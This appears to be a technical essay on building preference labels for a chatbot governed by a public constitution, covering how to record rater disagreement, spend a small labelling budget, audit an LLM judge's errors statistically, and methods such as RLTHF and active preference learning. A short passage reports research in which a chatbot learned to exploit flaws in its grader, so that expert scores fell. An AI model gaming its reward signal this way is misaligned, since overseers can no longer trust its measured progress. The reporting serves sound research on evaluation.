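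For a public constitution, the people who voted on it have the best claim to decide, because the judge is supposed to apply the clauses as they meant them. Experts can still give the voters facts to consider. Crowd workers are a reasonable substitute if a trial shows that they label a sample of comparisons much as the voters do, though no one seems to have run such a trial.

The participants may themselves split into groups, as they did when Huang and colleagues sorted them by their votes. Suppose 80% of participants belong to group 1, where 65% choose Response B, and 20% belong to group 2, where 90% choose Response A. A majority vote favours B, with 54%. The rule that selected the clauses multiplies the two groups' support, which gives B 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065 and A 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315, so A wins. Using that rule for labels would be consistent with how the clauses were chosen, but it would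 also let a small, united group overrule a larger, divided one. Before anyone sees the labels, the project team should decide whether to allow that.

### Four ways to record a split

Suppose five participants label the two responses about a universal basic income, and three choose A. The team can record A as the winner, enter all five labels, enter a soft label of 0.6 for A, or leave the comparison out.

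Entering all five labels and entering the soft label are closer than they look. For a soft label s, a standard reward model adjusts its probability P that A is better to minimise

−s ln P − (1 − s) ln(1 − P),

which is lowest when P = s. With s at 0.6, the model aims for a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Three labels for A and two for B add up to exactly five times this quantity, so they have the same target but give the comparison five times the weight. A majority label sets s to 1, and training then keeps pushing the scores apart, as if everyone had agreed.

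Ali and colleagues compared several of these options by training seven models on the same toxicity ratings, with about three raters per response. A more negative number means a larger fall in toxicity.

| How the team handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Took one person's rating | −0.146 |
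| Kept only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Quantity probably explains part of this, since raters differed on 85% of the 1,761 responses and the unanimous set had only about 260 left. It doesn't explain why averaging did so much better than majority voting, because both give one rating per response. The majority of about three ratings also did hardly better than one person's rating, so a team that pays for several labels and records only the majority label may be wasting most of its money. But the outcome measured was lower toxicity, which is easier to score than whether a chatbot follows a clause as the public meant it.

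Keeping raters' disagreement in the data doesn't ensure that the reward model represents it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on every MultiPref label, it became less decisive about all comparisons, and its score gaps still identified those that divided raters slightly worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.44). A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, instead of a single score, reached 0.62 and predicted which response people preferred just as accurately. Soft labels can also improve the judge. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports that training judges to predict the full spread of preferences made them better calibrated and less sensitive to response order.

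Training favours whichever response scores higher, so if raters split 60–40 for response A, training still favours A, even when a soft label records the split perfectly. The soft label does not give the minority's preference a share of the chatbot's answers. The narrow gap between the scores only makes it easier for other considerations to outweigh the preference for A.

Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divided comparisons out of tests of general ability, which is sensible because a chatbot should not lose marks for siding with half of the public. Leaving them out of training data would remove the public's views on the questions that divide it most, and the chatbot would learn how to handle those questions from other comparisons. Whichever option the team chooses, it should keep the individual labels. A soft label of 0.5 can mean that all the raters found the responses equally good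 or that half strongly preferred each one, and someone may later need to know which.

### What 500 labels buy

A budget of 500 labels covers 500 comparisons once or 100 comparisons five times. Single ratings were the better use of the budget in the fact-checking experiment, but with public clauses the result depends on how divided the public is. Suppose a label is correct if it matches the majority of the public, and the judge is correct on 55% of the routed comparisons. The table gives the expected number of extra correct labels, using the majority vote when a comparison has five ratings.

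| Share of the public on the majority side | 500 comparisons, one label each | 100 comparisons, five labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 175 | 44 |
| 75% | 100 | 35 |
| 60% | 25 | 13 |
| 55% | 0 | 4 |

Single labels do better until the public is almost evenly split, when there is little to gain from either approach. Five raters can't reliably settle a close question, because if the public favours A by 55 to 45, a majority of the panel will still choose B about 41% of the time.

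The table assumes that the router can find 500 comparisons as hard for the judge as the first 100. If the judge is right on 55% of the first 100 but 70% of the next 400, and raters are right on 75% throughout, single labels add 20 + 20 = 40 correct labels, against 35 for the panels. If the judge were sufficiently more accurate on the next 400, the panels would add more.

Research on evaluation data suggests the same. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) measured how well some people's labels for the emotion in a line of dialogue predicted another person's label. On three datasets, a second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

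The answer changes if the team wants to know how divided people are. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated different ways to spend a fixed budget when comparing two models on subjective tasks such as spotting toxic comments. According to the summary in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), more items help most when the target is the majority's view, while more raters per item, often over ten, help most when the target is the range of opinion. Five labels are a poor basis for a soft label, because when the true share is 60%, the share among five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

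It also matters how many different people supply the labels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a 2026 follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues, simulated the same raters labelling whole batches of comments. The number of labels needed to tell two models apart by accuracy then rose from 500 to 2,500, because each person's habits recur throughout a batch. Ten people who label 50 comparisons each therefore reveal less about the public than 100 people who label five each. But spreading the labels across more people gives each of them less practice, which was found to make fact-checkers more accurate. On clauses that depend on interpretation, a wider range of people is probably worth more than practice, though a few practice comparisons for each person would add little work.

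A project with 500 labels could use 350 to label one comparison each and the other 150 to label 30 randomly chosen routed comparisons five times each. If raters match the public 75% of the time, those 30 comparisons would give an estimate of how often two raters agree, accurate to within about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the 63% agreement implied by Jung and colleagues' declined comparisons from the 80% on the accepted ones. If agreement is near 50%, single labels on the remaining comparisons would be close to random, and the team would do better to ask the participants what the clauses mean.

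## How can errors among the comparisons left to the judge be found?

Very little about the judge's errors elsewhere can be inferred from the human labels on routed comparisons, because the router picked those comparisons for being hard. In the fact-checking experiment, the judge was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 routed sentences and on about 125 of the 1,638 it kept, or 7.6%. The second figure could be calculated only because trained fact-checkers had labelled every sentence. A project with human labels for only the routed set could not tell whether the error rate on the kept set was 2% or 20%.

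To learn how good the judge's labels are on the comparisons it keeps, the team has to use part of its human labeling budget on an audit sample, a random selection of those comparisons for people to label. More routing by confidence will not find these errors, because a judge that consistently misreads a clause gives its mistakes high confidence. The calibration set helps up to a point, but the team chose its threshold because the judge's labels on that set passed the test, and the comparisons may have changed since.

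### Two hundred audits

The project with 10,000 comparisons and 500 human labels routes 300 comparisons to people, keeps the judge's labels on the other 9,700, and audits 200 of those at random. The raters find 16 errors, an error rate of 8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 13%, so the kept set contains about 480 to 1,220 wrong labels.

The audit corrects at most 16 labels. If the team had instead sent raters 200 hard comparisons, on which they were 30 percentage points more accurate than the judge, it would have gained about 60 correct labels. An audit of 100 comparisons would cost half as much, but with 8 errors the interval for the error rate would widen to between 4% and 15%.

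Raters' mistakes matter more in an audit than in routing, because the judge is usually right on the kept set. If the judge errs on 8% of comparisons and raters independently err on 15%, they disagree on about 21%, by the same formula as in the clause pilots. A team that counted every disagreement as a judge error would put the judge's error rate at more than twice its true value. Replacing the judge's labels with the raters' would also raise the number of wrong labels in the sample from 16 to 30.

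One remedy is to ask four more people about each disagreement and take the majority of the five labels. About 41 of the 200 comparisons would need this, requiring 164 extra labels, and the estimate would fall to about 8%. This procedure misses errors that the judge and the first rater share, but in this example, cases where the panel wrongly overrules the judge roughly offset them. Like the calibration set, it also misses any misreading that most people share with the judge.

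Raters should not see the judge's label, for the reasons given earlier. It also makes sense to mix the audited comparisons with the routed ones, so that raters can't guess which were easy for the judge.

### Adding the judge's own estimates

By chance, the 200 audited comparisons may be a little harder or easier than the rest of the kept set. The judge's confidence on all 9,700 can help correct for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few trusted labels with many predictions from a model that may be biased. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for comparison x, and y the human label. If there are N comparisons and people label n of them, the estimated average is

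(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)).

The first sum runs over all the comparisons and the second over the audited ones, so the estimate is the model's average prediction plus the average difference between the human labels and the model's predictions.

To estimate the error rate in the kept set, start with the error rate implied by the judge's confidence, which is one minus its average confidence. Suppose this is 5% for the kept set and 6% for the audited comparisons, but people find that 8% of the audited labels are wrong. The judge was overconfident by 2 percentage points on the audited comparisons, so the estimate for the kept set is 5 + (8 − 6) = 7%. This is lower than the audit's 8% because the audit happened to draw slightly harder comparisons than usual.

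The estimate is right on average, even with poor predictions, if two conditions hold. The audited comparisons must come from the same distribution as the rest, which rules out using routed labels in the second sum. The model must also not have been trained on the audit labels, so a team that uses its audit sample to train a predictor of the judge's errors needs a fresh sample to test the result.

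How much precision the method adds depends on how well the predictions track the errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²₍f−y₎/n + σ²₍f₎/N),

where the first variance is that of the differences and the second is that of the predictions. With thousands of comparisons the second term hardly matters, so the interval is narrow only if the differences vary little. On a kept set the gain will probably be small, because the router has already removed the comparisons with low confidence and the remaining scores are much alike. If the correlation between predicted and actual errors were 0.2, the 200 audits would be about as precise as 208 without the judge's confidence.

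### Auditing some clauses more than others

Like the calibration set, a random audit is a poor check on any one clause. A clause that makes up 2% of the kept set accounts for about four of the 200 audited comparisons. Even if people find no errors in those four, the judge could still be wrong on 40% of the comparisons under that clause, because a judge with that error rate has a 13% chance of getting all four right. Two errors out of four would be consistent with an error rate anywhere from roughly 15% to 85%.

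The team can audit a suspect clause more heavily, provided it then weights the results. Under this clause there are 194 kept comparisons. Suppose the team audits 50 of them and finds 20 errors, and audits 150 of the other 9,506 and finds 11. The raw total is 31 errors in 200 audits, or 15.5%, which is far too high for the kept set as a whole because the difficult clause takes up a quarter of the sample. Each audit under the clause represents 194/50 = 3.88 comparisons, and each of the others represents 9,506/150 = 63.4. The estimated number of errors is therefore

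20 × 3.88 + 11 × 63.4 ≈ 775,

or 8% of the kept set. The error rate under the clause is 40%, with an interval of about 28% to 54%, which is precise enough to act on. The margin of error for the kept set as a whole barely suffers, rising from about 3.8 points to 4.1.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give the general version. Let π(x) be the probability that the team audits comparison x, and let ξ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The estimate is

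(1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) × ξᵢ/π(xᵢ)].

Dividing by π gives more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to be sampled. The formula gives the prediction-powered estimate when every comparison is equally likely to be audited, and it reduces to the weighting in the clause example when f is always zero.

The estimate is most precise when π is proportional to the expected size of the prediction's error, which nobody knows in advance. Zrnic and Candès therefore substitute the model's uncertainty and audit more often where the model is less certain. In one of their experiments, this took over 80% fewer labels than a method without a model would have needed. Their data came from opinion surveys, the census and protein research, not from comparisons of chatbot responses.

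This approach gives unreliable estimates when the judge makes confident errors. Suppose the judge is so confident in a label that the comparison has only a 0.001 chance of being audited. If an audit includes that comparison and the label is wrong, the error counts as 1,000 errors and adds about 10 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Most audits will include no such error, so their estimates will be too low. The average over many audits is still correct, but a team may have the budget for only one.

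Zrnic and Candès fix this by mixing in some uniform sampling:

π_mixed(x) = (1 − τ) π(x) + τ × n/N,

where τ is between 0 and 1. With 200 audits of 9,700 comparisons and τ at 0.5, every comparison has at least a 1% chance of an audit, and no single error can add more than about one point. They used 0.5 as the default when they had no earlier labels from which to choose τ.

The right mixture of uncertainty sampling and random sampling depends on how good the uncertainty scores are. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rating from survey data, using a model deliberately trained on few examples. Sampling where the model was uncertain gave less precise estimates than sampling at random. Their method first estimates how large the model's errors are, then chooses a point between the two kinds of sampling,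 allowing for mistakes in that estimate. It did better than either one in this test.

A judge's confidence may well be a poor guide to where audits are needed. On the sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, Lail found that the judge's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, although its predictions of how people would split were off by three times as much as sampling noise would explain. A team adding audits would probably do better to target clauses with vague wording or a record of mistakes, and to keep a good share of the sample random to catch problems it has not thought of.

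### A limit on what judge scores can save

The team will also want to know how well the finished chatbot follows the constitution, which Huang and colleagues could not measure directly. The team could have people assess 200 of the chatbot's responses, have the judge assess thousands, and combine the two with the prediction-powered formula. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the chatbot, its scores can at most halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many scores are added.

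The proof assumes that people and the judge each score every response 1 or 0, for example 1 for following a clause and 0 for breaking it. People label a uniformly random sample, and the estimate must be unbiased and use only the scores, not the content of the prompts. The judge must agree with people at least half the time, but no more often than the chatbot earns a score of 1. Comparing those two rates makes most sense when judging a response is about as hard as writing a good one.

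Under these assumptions, the judge's scores multiply the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the chatbot, so the factor cannot exceed 2.

Suppose the chatbot follows a clause in 85% of its responses, and the judge assesses responses correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they follow the clause. The judge misjudges 20% of responses, while the chatbot breaks the clause in only 15%, so most of the responses the judge marks as failures do follow the clause. The correlation is 0.47 and the factor is 1.29. Even with unlimited judge scores, 200 human labels are only as informative as about 257 human labels alone.

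The factor was also usually below two when Dorner and colleagues calculated it for real judges. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was below two for every chatbot. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, only the much weaker Llama-2-7B exceeded two when the judge's scores were 0 or 1. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the factor a little, and took one more model slightly above two.

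High agreement with people does not guarantee a saving. If a chatbot follows a clause 90% of the time, a judge that approves every response agrees with people 90% of the time without identifying any of the failures. High agreement also does not ensure that a judge will rank chatbots correctly. Llama-3-70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but when Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the answer key, the ranking of ten leading models changed considerably. They also warn that letting a judge abstain when unsure can bias an evaluation, because a chatbot may do better or worse on the cases that remain.

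A more accurate judge can save more labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, the largest possible reduction in labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. This could happen where checking a response is much easier than writing one, as with a clause that forbids a particular kind of content. Auditing by clause or some other grouping can also help, though in tests with leading models it rarely saved more than half of the labels either.

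The limit also applies to the audit sample if a second judge helps to check the first. Because a comparison has only two possible labels, the second judge agrees with people about whether the first judge erred exactly as often as it agrees with them about the label. If the first judge is right on 92% of the kept set and the second is right on no more than 92%, using the second can at most halve the number of audits needed.

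The theorem concerns the precision of an estimate, so it doesn't limit how useful a judge's labels are for training. A judge that saves few human labels in an evaluation might still produce thousands of labels that a reward model can learn from.

### Evaluating with a poor judge

A weak judge can save very little human labelling. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) evaluated systems that look up documents and then answer questions from them. They estimated how often a system answered correctly when it had found the right documents and declined to answer when it had not. They had 200 human-labelled answers and added 5,000 labels from GPT-4o-mini, after estimating how often that judge was wrong. The extra labels narrowed the interval from 0.094 to 0.080, roughly what 75 more human labels would have achieved, and hardly changed the average error, which went from 0.0174 to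 0.0170.

The judge was good at recognising correct answers but also accepted 43% of the wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was right. Collecting thousands of approvals did little to change that. The task was factual question answering, and a small judge might do better or worse on a public clause, but if it approved too much there, its approval would also be weak evidence.

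Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get more out of a flawed judge by estimating its two kinds of error along with the chatbot's failure rate. Let θ be the share of responses that fail, t the share of failures that the judge catches, and u the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share of

u + (t − u)θ

of all responses. If it flags 20%, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good responses, then θ is 0.10/0.70, or 14%. If it wrongly flags 15% of good responses instead, θ is only 8%. A small mistake about the judge can therefore nearly double or halve the answer, and a few human labels may leave t and u very uncertain.

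The method restricts t and u to ranges that the human labels make plausible, then finds the three rates that together best fit the data. On a safety dataset, where Llama-3.3-70B judged whether a small chatbot's responses were unsafe, this reduced the average squared error by around 9% compared with the best existing methods. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, reduced it by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. These reductions are equivalent to collecting about 10% and 43% more human labels, respectively.

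This introduces some bias, so the factor-of-two limit, which covers only unbiased estimates, does not strictly apply. Shen and colleagues show that if a team fixes t and u at wrong values, the resulting bias does not disappear as the dataset grows. When failures are rare, a mistake in u matters most. A team checking a clause that its chatbot seldom breaks should therefore include plenty of good responses in its human sample, since the judge's false alarm rate can be measured only on those.

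## How far do a few human labels carry when a model is trained on them?

A human label that replaces the judge's label corrects one comparison. A reward model trained on the human labels can extend the correction to similar comparisons that nobody has read. In one experiment, human labels for 6% of a dataset raised agreement with the reference labels by about 15 percentage points, when relabelling alone could have added at most 6. But that 6% was almost 10,000 labels, and the researchers had first altered the human labels that looked most unusual.

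### One cycle of RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method they call reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It runs in cycles:

1. A judge labels every comparison, using a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. A reward model trains on the judge's labels.
3. The software scores both responses in each comparison, subtracts the score of the response the judge rejected from the score of the one it chose, and ranks the comparisons by this gap.
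4. The software flips the labels with the most negative gaps, without asking anyone.
5. People label the comparisons that come next in the ranking.
6. The software builds a new training set from the human labels, each repeated several times, and the judge's labels with large positive gaps. It leaves out the doubtful labels in between. A new reward model trains on this set, and the cycle starts again at step 3.

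A reward model can contradict labels it was trained on because it learns the overall pattern. Suppose a judge usually prefers summaries that keep the main point of a post, but once chose a summary that missed it. The reward model was trained on thousands of the usual choices, so it might score the summary the judge chose 2 points below the other, a gap of −2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the judge's choice a 12% probability of being the better summary.

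The ranked gaps form a curve that drops steeply at both ends, and the software sets the boundaries using the curve's two bends. If the upper bend is at a gap of 3, the software flips labels with gaps below −3, and people start labelling at −3. Xu and colleagues repeated each human label four times. They dropped many doubtful judge labels in the early cycles and fewer later, as the labels became more accurate.

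People also check a few of the judge's most strongly supported labels at the start, to confirm that it does the task broadly correctly. They check less than 0.1% of the data, which would include only one or two comparisons for each of 75 clauses, so a judge that misapplied one clause would pass.

### What the labels achieved

The experiments used HH-RLHF, with 161,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, with 93,000 comparisons of summaries. GPT-4o was the judge. Agreement with the reference labels on separate test comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF, with human labels for 6% of the dataset, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR, with human labels for 7%. When the final reward model relabelled each whole dataset and a new reward model trained on those labels, agreement reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

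Agreement hardly improved when the same number of human labels went to randomly chosen comparisons. Xu and colleagues report that their method gained 15.9 times as much per label as random labelling on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, which implies that random labelling gained about 1 point on HH-RLHF and 2 points on TL;DR.

Using a weaker judge made little difference once humans had labeled 10% of each dataset. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR, but with those labels it was 0.4 points behind on HH-RLHF and 0.2 points ahead on TL;DR. This is encouraging for projects that use a cheap judge, though GPT-4o mini was already fairly good at both tasks at the start.

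Xu and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows agreement after each cycle, with and without the repeated human labels and the removal of doubtful judge labels.

| Human labels so far (HH-RLHF / TL;DR) | HH-RLHF, full method | HH-RLHF, without repeating or dropping | TL;DR, full method | TL;DR, without repeating or dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
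| 0 / 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1,610 / 930 | 79.9% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 74.4% |
| 3,220 / 1,860 | 82.7% | 76.0% | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| 4,830 / 2,790 | 84.7% | 75.3% | 82.5% | 74.9% |
| 6,440 / 3,720 | 87.6% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 74.7% |
| 8,050 / 4,650 | 87.7% | 75.8% | 83.7% | 76.0% |

When no labels were repeated or dropped, adding 8,050 well-chosen human labels raised agreement on HH-RLHF by less than a point. The reward model kept learning from the judge's mistakes, which outnumbered the human corrections. Five cycles with no human labels brought agreement to 75.7%, about the same as with them.

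The random baseline only mixed human labels in with the judge's. Choosing comparisons carefully but mixing the labels in the same way did about as well as that baseline, so careful selection can't explain the gain by itself. Xu and colleagues did not report a test that chose comparisons at random but repeated the human labels and dropped the doubtful ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain a project could get without routing.

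Finally, they trained a small chatbot on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the chatbot's responses from before and after this training. The table shows how often the trained version won.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
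| Judge only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| Judge plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

On HH-RLHF, training on the judge's labels alone did not improve the chatbot. Training with RLTHF worked better than training on a full set of human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to cleaner data. With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the lead over human labels is small but probably not just chance. A language model picked the winners, and it is unknown whether people would have agreed with its choices.

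### Why the gain exceeds the ceiling

Relabelling alone could have raised accuracy on HH-RLHF to at most 80.7%. The reward model reached 89.6% on comparisons that no one had labelled during the project, so it must have learned something general from the corrections, such as raters' preference for a certain kind of refusal.

A test of batch sizes supports this. When people labelled in several rounds, with a new reward model trained after each, agreement was up to 4.2 points higher by the fourth cycle than when they labelled everything at once. The early labels had apparently corrected the reward model on similar comparisons, so later labels could correct other mistakes. Splitting the budget into very small rounds didn't help further, and Xu and colleagues recommend about two rounds.

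The corrections were more concentrated than 6% implies, because Xu and colleagues ran the cycles on only a random quarter of the dataset. People labelled 4% of that quarter in each of six cycles, or 24% in total. GPT-4o was wrong on about 25% of comparisons, so perfect routing could have corrected almost all of its mistakes in the quarter directly. On TL;DR, people labelled 28% of the quarter and the judge was wrong on about 21%. Most of the human labour saved was on the other three quarters, which the reward model labelled without human help.

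### Could a community project afford it?

In label counts, 6% of HH-RLHF is about 9,700 and 7% of TL;DR is about 6,500. The project in the earlier examples has 500.

At two minutes per comparison and $20 an hour, 9,700 labels would take about 320 hours and cost $6,500. If 1,000 people had voted on the constitution, they could supply the labels by doing ten comparisons each. A funded project could manage this, but many volunteer groups could not. Collecting five labels per comparison, to allow for disagreement among raters, would raise the cost to over $32,000.

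The experiments give little support for applying the percentage instead, which would be only 600 of the project's 10,000 comparisons at 6%. When Xu and colleagues used an eighth of each dataset instead of a quarter, the highest accuracy they could reach fell, because the reward model had less variety to learn from. An eighth of HH-RLHF is about 20,000 comparisons, twice as many as the project has.

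The early cycles are a better guide for a small budget. On TL;DR, the first 930 labels added 3.4 points. A project that collected 500 might gain one or two points on a task as clear as summarising, if the judge first labelled tens of thousands of comparisons. Judge labels cost little, so a small project may benefit from generating far more comparisons than people could read.

### The altered reference labels

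These experiments used simulated raters and collected no new human labels. When the method required a human label, the software looked up the reference label, so the simulated raters were always right. Some reference labels also differed from what people had chosen. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the labels it contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF (about 40,000 comparisons) and 20% in TL;DR (about 19,000).

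Some labels in HH-RLHF and TL;DR were flipped because both datasets contain many careless ones. Raters' mistakes tend to fall among the comparisons that the method sends to people, so without flipping they would have entered the training set and spread in later cycles. Flipping appears to have helped, since a chatbot trained on the flipped HH-RLHF labels won 55.7% of the time, against 51.0% for one trained on the originals. On TL;DR, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%.

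*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) set a more cautious precedent by flipping only the 10% of labels that reward models contradicted most, in the belief that most of them were wrong. Xu and colleagues flipped every contradicted label. Some were surely mistakes, but others may have come from a rater who noticed something unusual about a response. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that people's choices can look weak or inconsistent because a difference is hard to spot, even when it matters to those who spot it. For example, if most raters prefer tables but a blind rater rejects one that a screen reader can't handle, the software would flip the blind rater's label.

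Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments do not establish whether the flipped labels were wrong. A language model's judgments may well reflect the same common preferences that flipping strengthens, and so favor the resulting chatbot.

Flipping also made the test easier, because the flipped reference labels followed a pattern that a reward model could learn. The reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels agreed with only 75% of them, even though its training included them all, so the method would have been very unlikely to reach 89.6% agreement with the original labels. If its remaining errors against the flipped labels were unrelated to the flips, it would have matched the original labels on about 70% of comparisons (0.75 × 0.896 + 0.25 × 0.104).

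When the labels come from real raters, repeating them also repeats the raters' mistakes. Jung and colleagues' data suggested that single raters match a large panel on at most 75% of hard comparisons. At that rate, about 2,400 of 9,700 human labels would be wrong, and repeating each label four times would put about 9,700 wrong entries into the training set. A public project should test the method with new labels from its own participants before relying on these results.

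### Choosing the comparisons that teach the most

Active preference learning spends a limited budget on the comparisons that should improve a reward model the most, usually without any labels from a judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, adds that a project can choose its raters the same way.

Researchers disagree about which comparisons are most useful for training. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects near-ties for labelling, meaning pairs of responses with similar scores. RLTHF leaves most near-ties out, on the grounds that the judge is right on a little over half of them and people would correct fewer mistakes there. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality because they are good for training the chatbot. They matched or beat the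 results from standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

The largest reported saving is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, where fewer than 20,000 choices between responses did as well as 200,000 under the standard method. The chatbot writes 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict which response in each pair a person would choose. The method then selects for labeling the pair on which their predictions vary most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it selected "positive" and "Neutral" instead of "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Part of the saving came from updating the chatbot and reward model after every 64 choices.

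A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro made these choices in place of people. It applied one consistent set of preferences with some random noise, whereas members of the public may read a clause in several ways. 20,000 labels is still 40 times the budget of 500.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), however, found that choosing comparisons by uncertainty gave little or no improvement over choosing them at random and took about 20 times as long per cycle. The study trained chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters on helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions, using labels from reward models and GPT-5 models. The one clear advantage of choosing by uncertainty was stability in harmlessness training. The smallest chatbots sometimes lost much of their general ability when trained on random comparisons, and choosing by uncertainty largely prevented this for Gemma-2B.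 The study tested only one selection method, so others might do better.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection in simulated control tasks. Active selection often worked when a program supplied perfectly consistent labels, but no active method beat random choice when the labels came from a crowd.

These findings are compatible with the large gains from RLTHF. Active learning leaves comparisons that people don't label out of the training set, while a hybrid dataset includes them with the judge's labels, which may be wrong. Finding those mistakes, or at least keeping them out, helps more than finding the most informative new comparison. A small project should probably remove doubtful judge labels before trying elaborate methods of choosing comparisons for people to label.

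### Scarce expert feedback

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks where good judgement is scarce and there is no answer to check. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, writing detailed feedback and giving a score, and a weaker model learned to grade the remaining outputs.

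Training against the weaker model's own grades recovered 8% of the possible improvement in the stories and 39% in the research plans. After that, the chatbot began to exploit flaws in the grading, and the expert's scores fell. Ye and Benton tried two ways of using expert feedback to improve the grader.

Putting the feedback into the grader's instructions as a written guide recovered about 35% of the improvement in the stories. This took around 3,000 expert grades, a fiftieth of what direct expert grading would take. The guide did not help with the research plans, where the grader was already stronger. Writing each guide took only 10 graded examples. Most of the expert grades went into choosing among candidate guides and checking whether the chatbot was still improving. A community project could improve its judge's instructions with a handful of labels, but it would need hundreds more to check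 whether the new instructions worked.

Training the grader on the feedback worked much better. For the stories, it recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert grades, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For the research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with 10 times fewer. Even the version that used the fewest grades started with 3,000 graded stories and added 1,500 in each round.

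A grader trained only on the expert's scores was exploited within about 200 training steps of each update, but one trained only on the expert's written comments did as well as one trained on both. A comparison label holds even less information than a score, so asking raters for a sentence or two of explanation could be worth their time. However, *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), a study of experts scoring business proposals, found that their judgement varied from person to person and was partly tacit, so experts cannot always explain it.

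Ye and Benton also tried sending the expert the examples on which the grader's scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method improved the grader more than choosing examples at random. They chose from only about 100 examples and used the chosen ones to write instructions, so the result may not apply to larger training sets.

Another option is to train the judge. *JudgePanel* (2026) proposes adapting a judge to a new subject with 200 to 500 human-labelled examples. Several models write out a deliberation for each example, and the judge trains on these. A small project could collect that many labels, but the deliberations must explain labels that human raters chose. If a deliberation gives a plausible reason that the raters never had, the judge will learn that reason.

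### Does a correction on a rare clause spread?

A few hundred consistent labels can change a reward model greatly. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, even when the other response was harmful. The researchers flipped the labels on up to 1,000 comparisons where this pattern was strongest. This raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on the data from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities hardly changed.

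However, refusals were common in that data, and the flipped labels all reflected the same preference. A rare clause might get five or ten labels, and comparisons under other clauses may favor the opposite behavior. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the responses but usually not the clause, so the model has no direct way to detect that a different rule applied.

Take clause 23 ("balanced and objective information"). Suppose 400 of the judge's comparisons set a response that gives both sides equal space against one that weighs the evidence, and the judge chose equal space in 280. People then label 20 more, all on public policy, and choose the response that weighs the evidence every time. If the reward model treats all of these comparisons alike, it will give equal space a probability of

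280 / (400 + 20) = 67%.

Repeating the human labels four times lowers this to 280/480, or 58%, and equal space still wins. The corrections have been drowned out.

But suppose the reward model learns to treat policy questions separately. Only 60 of the judge's 400 comparisons concern policy, and the judge chose equal space in 42 of them. With the human labels repeated four times, the probability is now

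42 / (60 + 80) = 30%.

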